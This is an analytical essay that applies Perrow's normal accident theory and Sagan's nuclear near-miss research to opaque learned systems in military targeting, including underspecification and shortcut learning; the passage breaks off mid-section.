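# Normal accident theory and the operational risk of opaque military AI

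## Perrow's theory and the learned systems armed forces use

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies keep having serious accidents even when careful people design and run them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems combine hidden interactions between their parts with very little slack, so that a few small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. Armed forces are now using learned systems in weapons and in choosing targets. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data, whereas older software follows rules that engineers wrote. The question is whether this use creates accidents that better engineering cannot remove, or only ordinary ones that testing and repair can deal with.

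Much policy depends on the answer. Ordinary faults can be addressed with more testing and better training. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article restating his theory, Perrow drew the harsher conclusion that systems that can kill hundreds of people at once should be abandoned, sharply scaled back, or completely redesigned.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's argument starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail, so people add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, interact in a way that the designers did not anticipate and the operators were not trained for. The interaction bypasses the safeguards and confuses the operators, and if failures can also spread quickly, part or all of the system fails. Perrow calls this a normal accident or system accident. He distinguishes it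 from the much more common component failure accident, in which a part breaks, the consequences follow in an understandable order, and someone could have prevented it.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee or cannot see. A system without it is linear. An assembly line is linear because a breakdown in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble can spread along a path unrelated to the order of production. Perrow's other marks of complexity include feedback loops, instruments that give only indirect information, and limited understanding of the process. A more sophisticated machine is not necessarily more complex in this sense. Perrow rates the jet engine as more linear than the piston engine.

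Tight coupling means little slack in time, resources or alternatives between one step of a process and the next. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that a tightly coupled process, once started, must finish within a certain period. Nobody can pause it, reorder it or improvise a substitute. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

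Perrow crossed the two properties to make a chart. Some of its entries:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | dams, rail transport | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | universities, research firms, "military adventures" |

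Normal accidents belong to the top right cell. A dam failure can kill thousands, but it is not a normal accident because it results from a component giving way. Perrow assigned the positions by judgement rather than measurement. In the later article he singled out one study, by Wolf and Berniker, that had made the two variables measurable for chemical plants.

Systems can also move on the chart. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, and Perrow thought that almost all the systems that began in the dangerous cell had become more loosely coupled or more linear. So the claim that engineering cannot remove normal accidents applies only to engineering that adds warnings and safeguards without changing the complexity or the coupling. Redesign can work, though it usually makes the system less efficient.

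### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, which shows what "interaction" means in practice. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* attributes this to a mechanical or electrical failure. Scharre (2016), retelling the story from Perrow's book in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut the pumps off.

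The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Fission stopped, but the decaying material in the core still gave off about 6 percent of the earlier heat, which had to be removed. Emergency pumps started at once, but no water reached the steam generators because someone had left a valve closed on each of the two emergency lines. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag hid one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

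Pressure in the reactor's own cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should. The valve then stuck open while the instruments showed it closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They had no gauge for the water level around the core because the vessel was always full in normal running and the designers had seen no need for one. Staff instead judged the level from the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls pressure, where the reading was high. They feared that the tank would fill up, so they cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do. The core overheated and, by Perrow's account, more than half of it melted.

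According to Scharre, the first failures and automatic responses occurred within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Perrow credits the insight of a new arrival, about two hours into the accident, with saving the rest of the core. He counts four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself.

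The harm outside the plant was tiny. The NRC estimates that about two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

Several investigations blamed the operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been minor if they had left the emergency cooling on, but held that this did not explain the fundamental causes. The plant was also badly run. It was operating with valves closed in breach of its licence, and a shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Perrow concedes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. His theory also requires that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had, and an accident at a badly run plant cannot establish that.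 Better evidence would come from an organisation that took safety very seriously, which is why the political scientist Scott Sagan's later work on near-misses in the US nuclear arsenal matters so much in the debate.

### The dilemma, and the word "normal"

Tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. In a tightly coupled system, processes are fast and fixed, so someone at the top with a view of the whole has to give orders that everyone follows at once. In a complex system, small failures interact in strange ways that only the people close to the equipment can work out, and they need the freedom to act. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time. He found that risky systems mostly erred towards centralisation, and he had no remedy short of massive redesign.

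In Perrow's theory, a "normal" accident is one whose possibility is built into the system, even if it rarely happens. Perrow cites Scott Snook's study of two American fighters that shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather. Many small mistakes and faulty assumptions combined to cause the shootdown, which happened once in more than 1,000 sorties.

Later writers have used "normal accident" more loosely than Perrow does. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the updated book, held that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* had perfectly confirmed Perrow's theory. Perrow says that none of the four was a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. Scharre nonetheless lists *Challenger* among his examples. If every disaster in a complicated system counts as normal,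 no accident could count as evidence against the theory, and an army could dismiss an ordinary software bug as unavoidable.

A second, less obvious slippage occurs when Scharre argues, as he often does, that even a very unlikely failure becomes nearly certain with enough use. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. That is true, but it applies equally to dams and household appliances. In a complex system, nobody can list the dangerous combinations beforehand, so nobody can estimate *p* with confidence. Scharre makes this argument too, and it is the only one of the two that depends on Perrow's theory.

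Before the year 2000, many people feared that date errors in computers would set off a worldwide chain of failures. The failures that did occur stayed isolated, and Perrow admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

### How a learned system is made

Suppose an army wants software that can tell whether a drone picture shows a tank. In the older method, an engineer writes rules, such as answering "tank" if the picture contains both an outline of a certain size and a long straight shape on top. The engineer chooses each test and can explain why it is there.

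To build a learned system, a team collects many thousands of pictures, and people label each one "tank" or "not a tank". The team then sets up a model, a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out more or less random, and so do the model's answers. During training, a computer runs a picture through the model, compares the answer with the label, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the model makes few errors on the training pictures. The team holds back some labelled pictures as a test set. The model's score on those estimates how well it will do on new pictures, provided that they resemble the old ones.

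Engineers choose the data, the form of the calculation and the measure of error, but nobody writes the rule that separates a tank from a truck. Any such rule is spread across the system's parameters, and an engineer can print out every one of them and still be unable to explain a wrong answer. Such a system is opaque, meaning that people can observe its outputs but cannot explain or predict them from its internal workings. Language models are produced by the same procedure on a far larger scale. They are first trained to predict the next piece of a text, and further training shapes how they respond to requests.

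Learned systems are usually more opaque than rule-based ones, but Scharre points out that a large enough rule-based system can also become opaque, even to its designers.

### What armed forces were using by late 2026

One widely used platform is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. Defense Department officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, about one every three minutes. They also say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The officials' figures measure output. They include no error rate and do not separate what the software found from what analysts found.

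Maven Smart System has spread fast. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to the Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), and in November the Coast Guard was pursuing it as well, according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). If the older systems are no longer there to fall back on, replacing them is a step towards tighter coupling on Perrow's chart.

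Weapons that pick their own targets are older than machine learning. Scharre describes the Harpy, a munition that can circle for more than two and a half hours, search a wide area for enemy radars and dive into one. A hand-written rule can match a radar's signal, but trucks and small boats often give off no such signal, so software has to recognise them by their appearance. Learned systems are much better at that than hand-written rules.

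Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a Russian-language news summary of a study by the US Government Accountability Office, names automatic target recognition as the American military's top priority for AI. The Army plans sensors for its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle that would find and track enemy drones in real time, and the Navy is bringing target recognition to uncrewed vessels. Special Operations Command is building a system called CHAOS so that air and sea drones from different manufacturers can operate together autonomously. Because each manufacturer's drones run their own software, combining them creates many opportunities for unforeseen interactions.

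Language models are less directly involved in firing weapons. US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are developing AI agents for cyber operations, with a language model powering the single interface that gathers the data. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have lost contact with higher command. This is an odd mix of the central and local control in Perrow's dilemma, because the decision moves down to the unit but the unit relies on software that people elsewhere trained.

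### How the theory reached military AI

Perrow's original chart included nuclear weapons and early warning, so applying his theory to military AI was a short step. John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) took that step in a talk in New York in October 2014, on catastrophic accidents in complex systems and what they imply for human control of weapons. Scharre's study followed in February 2016, and in it he thanked Borrie for his comments. Later that year, UNIDIR published *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), an unsigned paper that drew on an expert meeting Borrie and Scharre both attended. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, then extended the argument to AI in general and relied heavily on Scharre's study and the UNIDIR paper. The agreement among these works is weaker evidence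 than it looks, because they develop one line of thought within a small circle of people. None of them tests the theory on a body of accidents involving learned systems, since hardly any such record existed in those years.

UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be both highly complex and very tightly coupled. Its argument for complexity is straightforward, since the relationships between a network's parameters are opaque and operators therefore cannot fully understand what the network has learned. Its argument for tight coupling is weaker. UNIDIR observes that many applications consist of a single network that is largely opaque once trained, but this is further evidence of opacity and does little to show that the system lacks slack. One could support the claim of tight coupling by noting that a single network offers no intermediate point at which a person might step in.

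Scharre attributes complexity and coupling to different causes. Complexity rises with the size and opacity of the software, whether or not it was trained. Coupling rises when a military takes the human out of the loop, because a person who must approve each engagement provides slack. He measures the resulting danger by damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. On this view, an opaque classifier that only advises an officer is much less worrying than a simple one that fires by itself.

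Maas makes the boldest version of the argument. He says that AI increases both interactive complexity and tight coupling, and that its speed makes its coupling "arguably exceed" that of nuclear reactors. He allows two exceptions. One is where slow human organisations act on the output, as in criminal sentencing, because they have time to catch errors. The other is where everyone involved wants safe operation, as in healthcare, because they can share what they learn. He argues that neither exception holds in military competition, where data are poor, speed gives an advantage and the enemy is trying to make the system fail.

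That seems too sweeping for a platform like Maven, whose output can pass through analysts and commanders before anyone fires. How much slack they provide depends on how long they look at each target, which can't be inferred from a rate of one target every three minutes across a whole force, because many people work in parallel.

A more basic difficulty with all three accounts is that, in Perrow's scheme, a single classifier that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher is a component failure, however opaque the classifier may be. A normal accident needs several failures that interact. Opacity still matters because Perrow lists limited understanding and indirect information among the things that make a system complex. An operator who cannot tell why a component gave an answer is badly placed to notice when that answer has combined with a fault somewhere else. But opacity alone does not show that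 a system is complex. Whether a given weapon belongs in the top right cell depends on the sensors that feed the learned part, the other software that uses its output, and the time people have to object.

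## Nuclear near-misses and whether organisations can prevent accidents

Three Mile Island was badly run, so it could not show whether good management prevents normal accidents. The American nuclear arsenal was a much better test, because the people running it had money, military discipline and strong reasons to be careful. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used the arsenal's safety record to compare Perrow's theory with its main rival, high reliability theory, which holds that well-run organisations can operate hazardous technology almost without serious accidents.

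### High reliability theory

The rival theory grew out of field studies. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues chose organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, and studied how they managed it. Their subjects included nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid, as Dietterich recounts in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). They also studied air traffic control.

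They found that leaders in these organisations put safety first and fund it. The organisations have redundancy, meaning spare people, equipment and channels of communication, so that one failure does little harm. They also have a strong safety culture, which lets leaders trust the people nearest the danger to act without waiting for orders. They learn from near-misses as well as accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) gives a similar list and adds imagining and simulating failures before they happen.

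Organisations get much of their reliability from redundancy. If a device fails once in a thousand demands, two of them will fail together only once in a million, provided their failures are independent.

Aircraft carriers are the best-known case. Crews launch and land aircraft within metres of fuel, bombs and other aircraft, yet serious accidents are rare. According to Dietterich, any member of such an organisation can raise an alarm and halt operations. Authority follows rank in quiet periods and passes to whoever has the expertise when operations speed up. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes the same flexibility. If it works, this flexibility could resolve Perrow's dilemma by letting the organisation be centralised and decentralised at different times.

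This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the researchers chose organisations for their good records. They cannot easily tell which habits produced those records and which are also common in organisations that have accidents. The technology may also partly explain the records. A carrier in peacetime can stop flying in bad weather, or send a pilot round for another attempt at landing. By Perrow's own account, air traffic control became safer as separation rules loosened its coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

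Nuclear weapons looked like the best case for high reliability theory. Leaders dreaded an accident, the budget paid for duplicate warning systems, and the armed forces could select, train and isolate their staff. The theory therefore predicts very few dangerous incidents, and fewer as the organisation learns. Perrow's normal accident theory predicts that small failures will keep combining, that some safeguards will contribute, and that one combination will eventually cause an accident. When Sagan began his research, there had been no accidental nuclear war or accidental nuclear explosion. Both theories are consistent with a long period without accidents, so he searched formerly classified archives for near-misses.

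### Duluth and Thule

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the US Air Force scattered 161 F-106 fighters across the northern United States, according to Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*. The fighters could carry nuclear missiles for use against bombers, and scattering them made it harder for a Soviet strike to destroy them on the ground. Some went to Volk Field in Wisconsin, a small base without a control tower.

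At about midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a black bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases. War History Online's *The Time A Black Bear Nearly Set Off A Nuclear War* explains that someone had crossed the wires at Volk Field in the rush to get the base ready, so the pilots there heard the signal to take off for combat. They boarded their armed aircraft. According to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, a commander who had realised the mistake drove onto the runway to block them.

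None of these faults was dangerous by itself. The guard's mistake affected Volk Field only because of the linked alarm and the bad wiring, and the bad wiring was so serious only because dispersal had put nuclear weapons there. The final barrier, a car on the runway, was improvised. Beach Combing (2014) corrects a popular, exaggerated version of the story in which the bear set nuclear bombers racing for take-off at its own airfield. The commander actually prevented the launch of nuclear-armed fighters whose crews thought a war had started, which is alarming but still several steps from a nuclear war.

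The crash at Thule, in Greenland, on 21 January 1968 involved a safeguard more directly. Thule had a radar for spotting Soviet missiles, and the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling above it. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the cause was a technical fault or an attack. The aircraft that day carried four hydrogen bombs and seven men, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026). Foam cushions over a heating vent caught fire, the cabin filled with smoke and the crew bailed out. One of them died. The bomber hit the sea ice near the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

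The crash could have been much worse if the aircraft had come down elsewhere. Wentworth, relaying the memories of a friend who worked at Thule, writes that it narrowly missed the building that held the cables of the Bomb Alarm, a network for reporting nuclear explosions. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the risk at Thule. Headquarters had three sources of information about the base (the radar, the bomber and the Bomb Alarm), and one crash in the wrong place could have cut off all of them. That loss of contact would have looked like the start of a surprise attack, although warning radars in Alaska and Britain would still have shown no missiles.

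This is a common-cause failure, in which several units fail for one shared reason. The bomber was overhead as a backup for the radar's communications, but its presence created a new way to lose both. In the conference abstract *Limits of safety*, Sagan argued more generally that extra safety devices in highly complex organisations often bring hidden common-cause failures. At Thule, the design of the bombs kept an explosion of the conventional charges from becoming a nuclear one, but the radar's survival owed more to luck. Washington soon stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, which removed the hazard by abandoning the activity, as Perrow recommends for the worst systems.

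### The false attacks of 1979 and 1980

By the late 1970s the United States used satellites to detect the heat of missile engines, and radars to track the missiles. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, processed the data and sent the results to command centres in and near Washington and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

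On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, using its working missile-warning computers. The simulated attack passed into the live warning display. Officials told the press that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that NORAD's commander later admitted his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. The false attack appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, and it looked like a real one. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a full-scale strike on command centres, bombers and missile bases. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

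The alarm ended because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD's officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. *Machine Failing* calls the American response "retaliation measures", which is too strong a term for precautions. In the best-known anecdote about that night, from Robert Gates's memoir, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from telephoning President Carter when word came that the attack was false. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the story may mix up two alarms. *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, from the National Security Archive, concerns an early-morning call to Brzezinski's assistant about a single missile, supposedly launched off Oregon.

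The alarms of June 1980 are better documented. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that the lines were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. No program compared the outgoing message with the data behind it, and NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending.

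At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. But SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, so the crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain how the officers recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and their data on submarine missiles went straight to each command post. The missile counts on the displays did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and they differed between command posts.

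Efforts to end the alarm caused further problems. A Pentagon officer called a high-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The call automatically started take-off preparations for the Pacific Command's airborne command post, and the aircraft left after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment in the same arrangement to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that NORAD had by then changed its software to catch a repeat, but that the change did not immediately identify the error.

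The June 1980 false alarm fits Perrow's pattern well. The chip fault was minor, and the filler message was itself a safety check. Together they became dangerous because nothing screened the outgoing messages and SAC's instructions required it to act before anyone had confirmed the warning.

Yet people caught the false alarms in both years because the designers had let them check sensor data that had not passed through the faulty part. The random numbers of June were also much easier to disbelieve than the exercise data, which was designed to look real. If a learned system merges all the sensor data and displays only its own conclusion, its users lose this check unless the designers keep the separate feeds. Users also have little reason to check when an error looks plausible.

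Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people caught the machines' errors. The small number of alarms that escalated supports their conclusion. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine conferences about signals or changes to the sensors, and 78 about possible threats to North America. By the senators' count, only four alarms between the start of 1979 and mid-1980 went up to the next level, and none reached the level that brings in the president. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a US General Accounting Office report, stated that the false alarms had "nearly caused an international crisis".

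Sagan objected to the senators' view because he thought the outcome depended on the circumstances. Officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false data, or if relations with Moscow had been in crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

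### Why the organisations learned badly

High reliability theory depends on organisations learning from such scares, and Sagan found that they learned poorly. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, and were reluctant to accept that parts of the system were badly designed. Such blame ends an inquiry early and gives staff a reason to keep quiet about the next mistake.

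Other interests competed with safety. Before the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer on which to test software, and its superiors refused for lack of funds. Afterwards they found $16 million for one. NORAD had also protested against having to use standard military computers that were too weak for its needs, and its commander had asked three times to have the managers of the upgrade nearby. GAO blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and a lack of software checks, and considered the failures preventable. It did not trace the alarms to these purchasing decisions, but the refusal of a test computer bears directly on what went wrong in 1979.

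*Machine Failing* argues that both theories start too late, because they examine how a military runs its software but neglect how contractors and procurement officials designed it. For example, discipline in the command post could not have changed the format of the filler message, which engineers had chosen years earlier.

Secrecy made learning even harder. The State Department wrongly told NATO allies that an earlier alert had caused the fighters to take off in November 1979. A six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980, a forerunner of the June ones, did not become public until 2012. Until June 1980, NORAD also kept no records of false messages its own equipment produced, so its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year.

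Confidence nevertheless returned quickly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March 1980, during a test of a radar site not yet in service, the system again treated a simulated target as real. Nine days later, NORAD's commander assured the head of the Air Force that strict safeguards would prevent a repetition of November. The June alarms had a different cause, so he was not exactly wrong, but safeguards against one failure are of limited use if the next arises from a different combination of faults.

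NORAD and SAC learned something from the false alarms. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980. Afterwards it changed the format of the filler message and installed a screen showing its outgoing warnings, while SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the bombers. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, warning failures continued after 1980 but did not set off alerts. This improvement counts in favour of high reliability theory. Deeper weaknesses took longer to fix. In GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), auditors testified that the system still used incompatible computers and that the central command centre was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply.

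### Can the theory be tested?

Sagan largely kept Perrow's definitions of complexity and coupling, which critics have attacked. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that the two concepts are too vaguely defined to measure and that very few accidents fit the theory. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) finds narrow definitions and ambiguous concepts in both theories, and says the debate confuses reliability with safety.

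That last criticism seems to me-and-you obvious only once somebody has made it.

A part is reliable if it meets its specification, and a system is safe if it does no harm. On 3 June 1980, SAC's bomber crews followed their instructions quickly and without error, which brought the country a little closer to an accident. An organisation can therefore be highly reliable and still unsafe if its people correctly carry out the wrong instructions.

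Another complaint is that no evidence could refute Perrow's theory. If a complex system has an accident, the theory seems confirmed, and if it has none, one may still happen later. High reliability theorists can similarly always say that an organisation which has an accident had stopped being highly reliable. Shrivastava and colleagues made this objection to both theories in *Human Relations* in 2009.

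Sagan's method partly answers the objection, because the theories make different predictions about what happens between accidents. If he had found backups that failed independently, open reporting and a steady fall in dangerous incidents in the archives, that would have counted against Perrow's theory. But Sagan looked for near-misses, much as his opponents had looked for successes, and with hindsight almost any mishap can be described as a chain of interacting failures. A firmer test would compare many systems that are equally well run but differ in complexity and coupling. Researchers need measures like the ones Wolf and Berniker made for chemical plants to do this.

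Perrow readily accepted that few accidents fit, since he had never meant the theory to cover component failures. In his 2009 reply to Shrivastava and colleagues, he maintained that system accidents will happen whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices, and that the rival theory cannot explain them. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory less useful as a guide to policy. If most accidents have ordinary causes, better management will prevent most accidents, even if Perrow is right about the rest. Some of his followers have extended the theory to cover component failures and mistakes between teams, which makes it fit many more accidents but also makes it even harder to refute.

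### The absence of accidental nuclear war

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weak evidence that the safeguards work, though people often cite it as proof. Suppose that each of the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb test, in 1949, carried the same independent probability *p* of such a war. If *p* were 1 percent, the chance of 77 years without one would be about 46 percent. That chance falls below 5 percent only if *p* is above roughly 3.8 percent. The record thus counts against a very high yearly risk, but it cannot distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 1 in 10,000, which is the difference that matters. The record is also subject to a selection effect, since a large enough nuclear war would leave few people to assess it.

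The near-misses are strong evidence against the optimistic prediction that a rich, disciplined and frightened organisation will rarely let small failures combine. They give weaker support to Perrow's claim that some combination of failures must eventually get past every safeguard. At Volk Field the last barrier was a man in a car, and at Thule it was partly where an aircraft happened to crash, but in 1979 and 1980 it was a cross-check that engineers had built for the purpose. Showing that such checks will fail within a given period would require the probability that they fail together, which neither Sagan nor his opponents could supply.

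## Why a learned system's failures cannot be derived from its design

Engineers traced the false alarms of June 1980, which led bomber crews to start their engines, to a faulty 46-cent chip. The chip had a single function, so anyone with the drawings could have worked out beforehand what a wrong digit in the message would do, although nobody had. Even a diligent analyst could not do this for a learned system, because its design contains no part dedicated to recognising tanks whose failure could be traced through the system.

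### From requirement to failure mode

A conventional weapon has requirements such as "the warhead must not arm within 200 metres of the launcher". Engineers meet this requirement with a component, perhaps a switch that closes only after a certain time in flight. An analyst then lists the ways the switch can fail. If it closes early, the warhead may arm beside the crew, and if it never closes, the weapon is a dud. The analyst may miss a failure that involves several parts interacting, as Perrow would expect, but each failure on the list can be traced to a specific part of the design, which engineers can test or strengthen.

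Suppose the requirement is to tell tanks from trucks. For a learned system, engineers express it as a data set of labelled pictures and a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong each answer is. The finished model may have 100 million parameters, and each typically has a slight effect on many answers. An analyst can compute the effect of making one parameter 10 percent larger, but the result does not relate to any particular requirement, because nobody assigned that parameter a purpose. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered manual reasoning about large networks impossible for this reason.

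Engineers normally separate verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it was the right system to build. Kroll, Smart and colleagues point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that correctness depends on someone having anticipated the full range of conditions in use. With a learned component, the data set largely serves as the specification. If nobody thought to include a condition in the data, the requirements omit it, the system is not trained for it, and the tests do not cover it.

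### Many models fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued that training is usually underspecified, meaning that it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data, much as the equation *x* + *y* = 10 has infinitely many solutions. Arbitrary choices then determine which model it returns. One such choice is the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the parameters' starting values.

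Researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on another large collection, that differed only in the last stage of training. They tested every copy on ordinary pictures, on artificially damaged ones, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

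| Test pictures | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The drop in the averages is far larger than the spread between copies. The drop comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it processes in use, which affects all the copies. Underspecification explains only the spread, so it accounts for less of these models' poor performance.

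Differences between copies of the same model are part of why nobody can predict how they will perform. The scores of the ResNet-50 copies were more than 20 times as spread out on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. Scores on one kind of damaged picture did not reliably predict scores on another either, so a buyer who chose the copy that was best on pixelated pictures would learn little about how it would perform on blurred ones. Average scores also hide disagreements over individual pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16 percent of ordinary pictures and on 51 percent of those in the ObjectNet dataset.

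D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a system meant for patients. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. In two of the copies, predicted risk matched actual disease nearly equally well on the four familiar camera types, but the two clearly differed on the fifth. An air force makes a similar change when it fits a new camera to its drones.

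Work on newer models finds related effects. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of language models trained with different seeds differed at each stage of training. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again but the smaller ones did not, and agreement was more reliable on common words than on rare ones. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) finds significant variation between seeds when a trained language model is trained further for a particular task, and warns that copies with the same overall accuracy can differ in which items they get right. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that, because of variation between seeds, claims that one model is better than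 another should require stronger evidence.

The differences between trained models have a pattern. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that models trained from four different seeds developed strikingly similar large-scale structure. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) shows that a small predictor can use one vision model's internal representation of a picture to partly predict how much other vision models will differ over it. An army could use a similar predictor to send doubtful pictures to a person. Larger models also seem to agree on many common cases, but copies still disagree most on rare ones, which more or less by definition include disguised launchers and surprise attacks.

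### Shortcuts

A model can fit its data without learning the intended task by learning a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so using it raised the test score, and more training on the same pictures would probably not have stopped the classifier from relying on it.

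*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the mostly invisible traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. In about 40 million web images with camera data attached, it found that a picture's subject correlates with the equipment used to take it. For example, pictures captioned as football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

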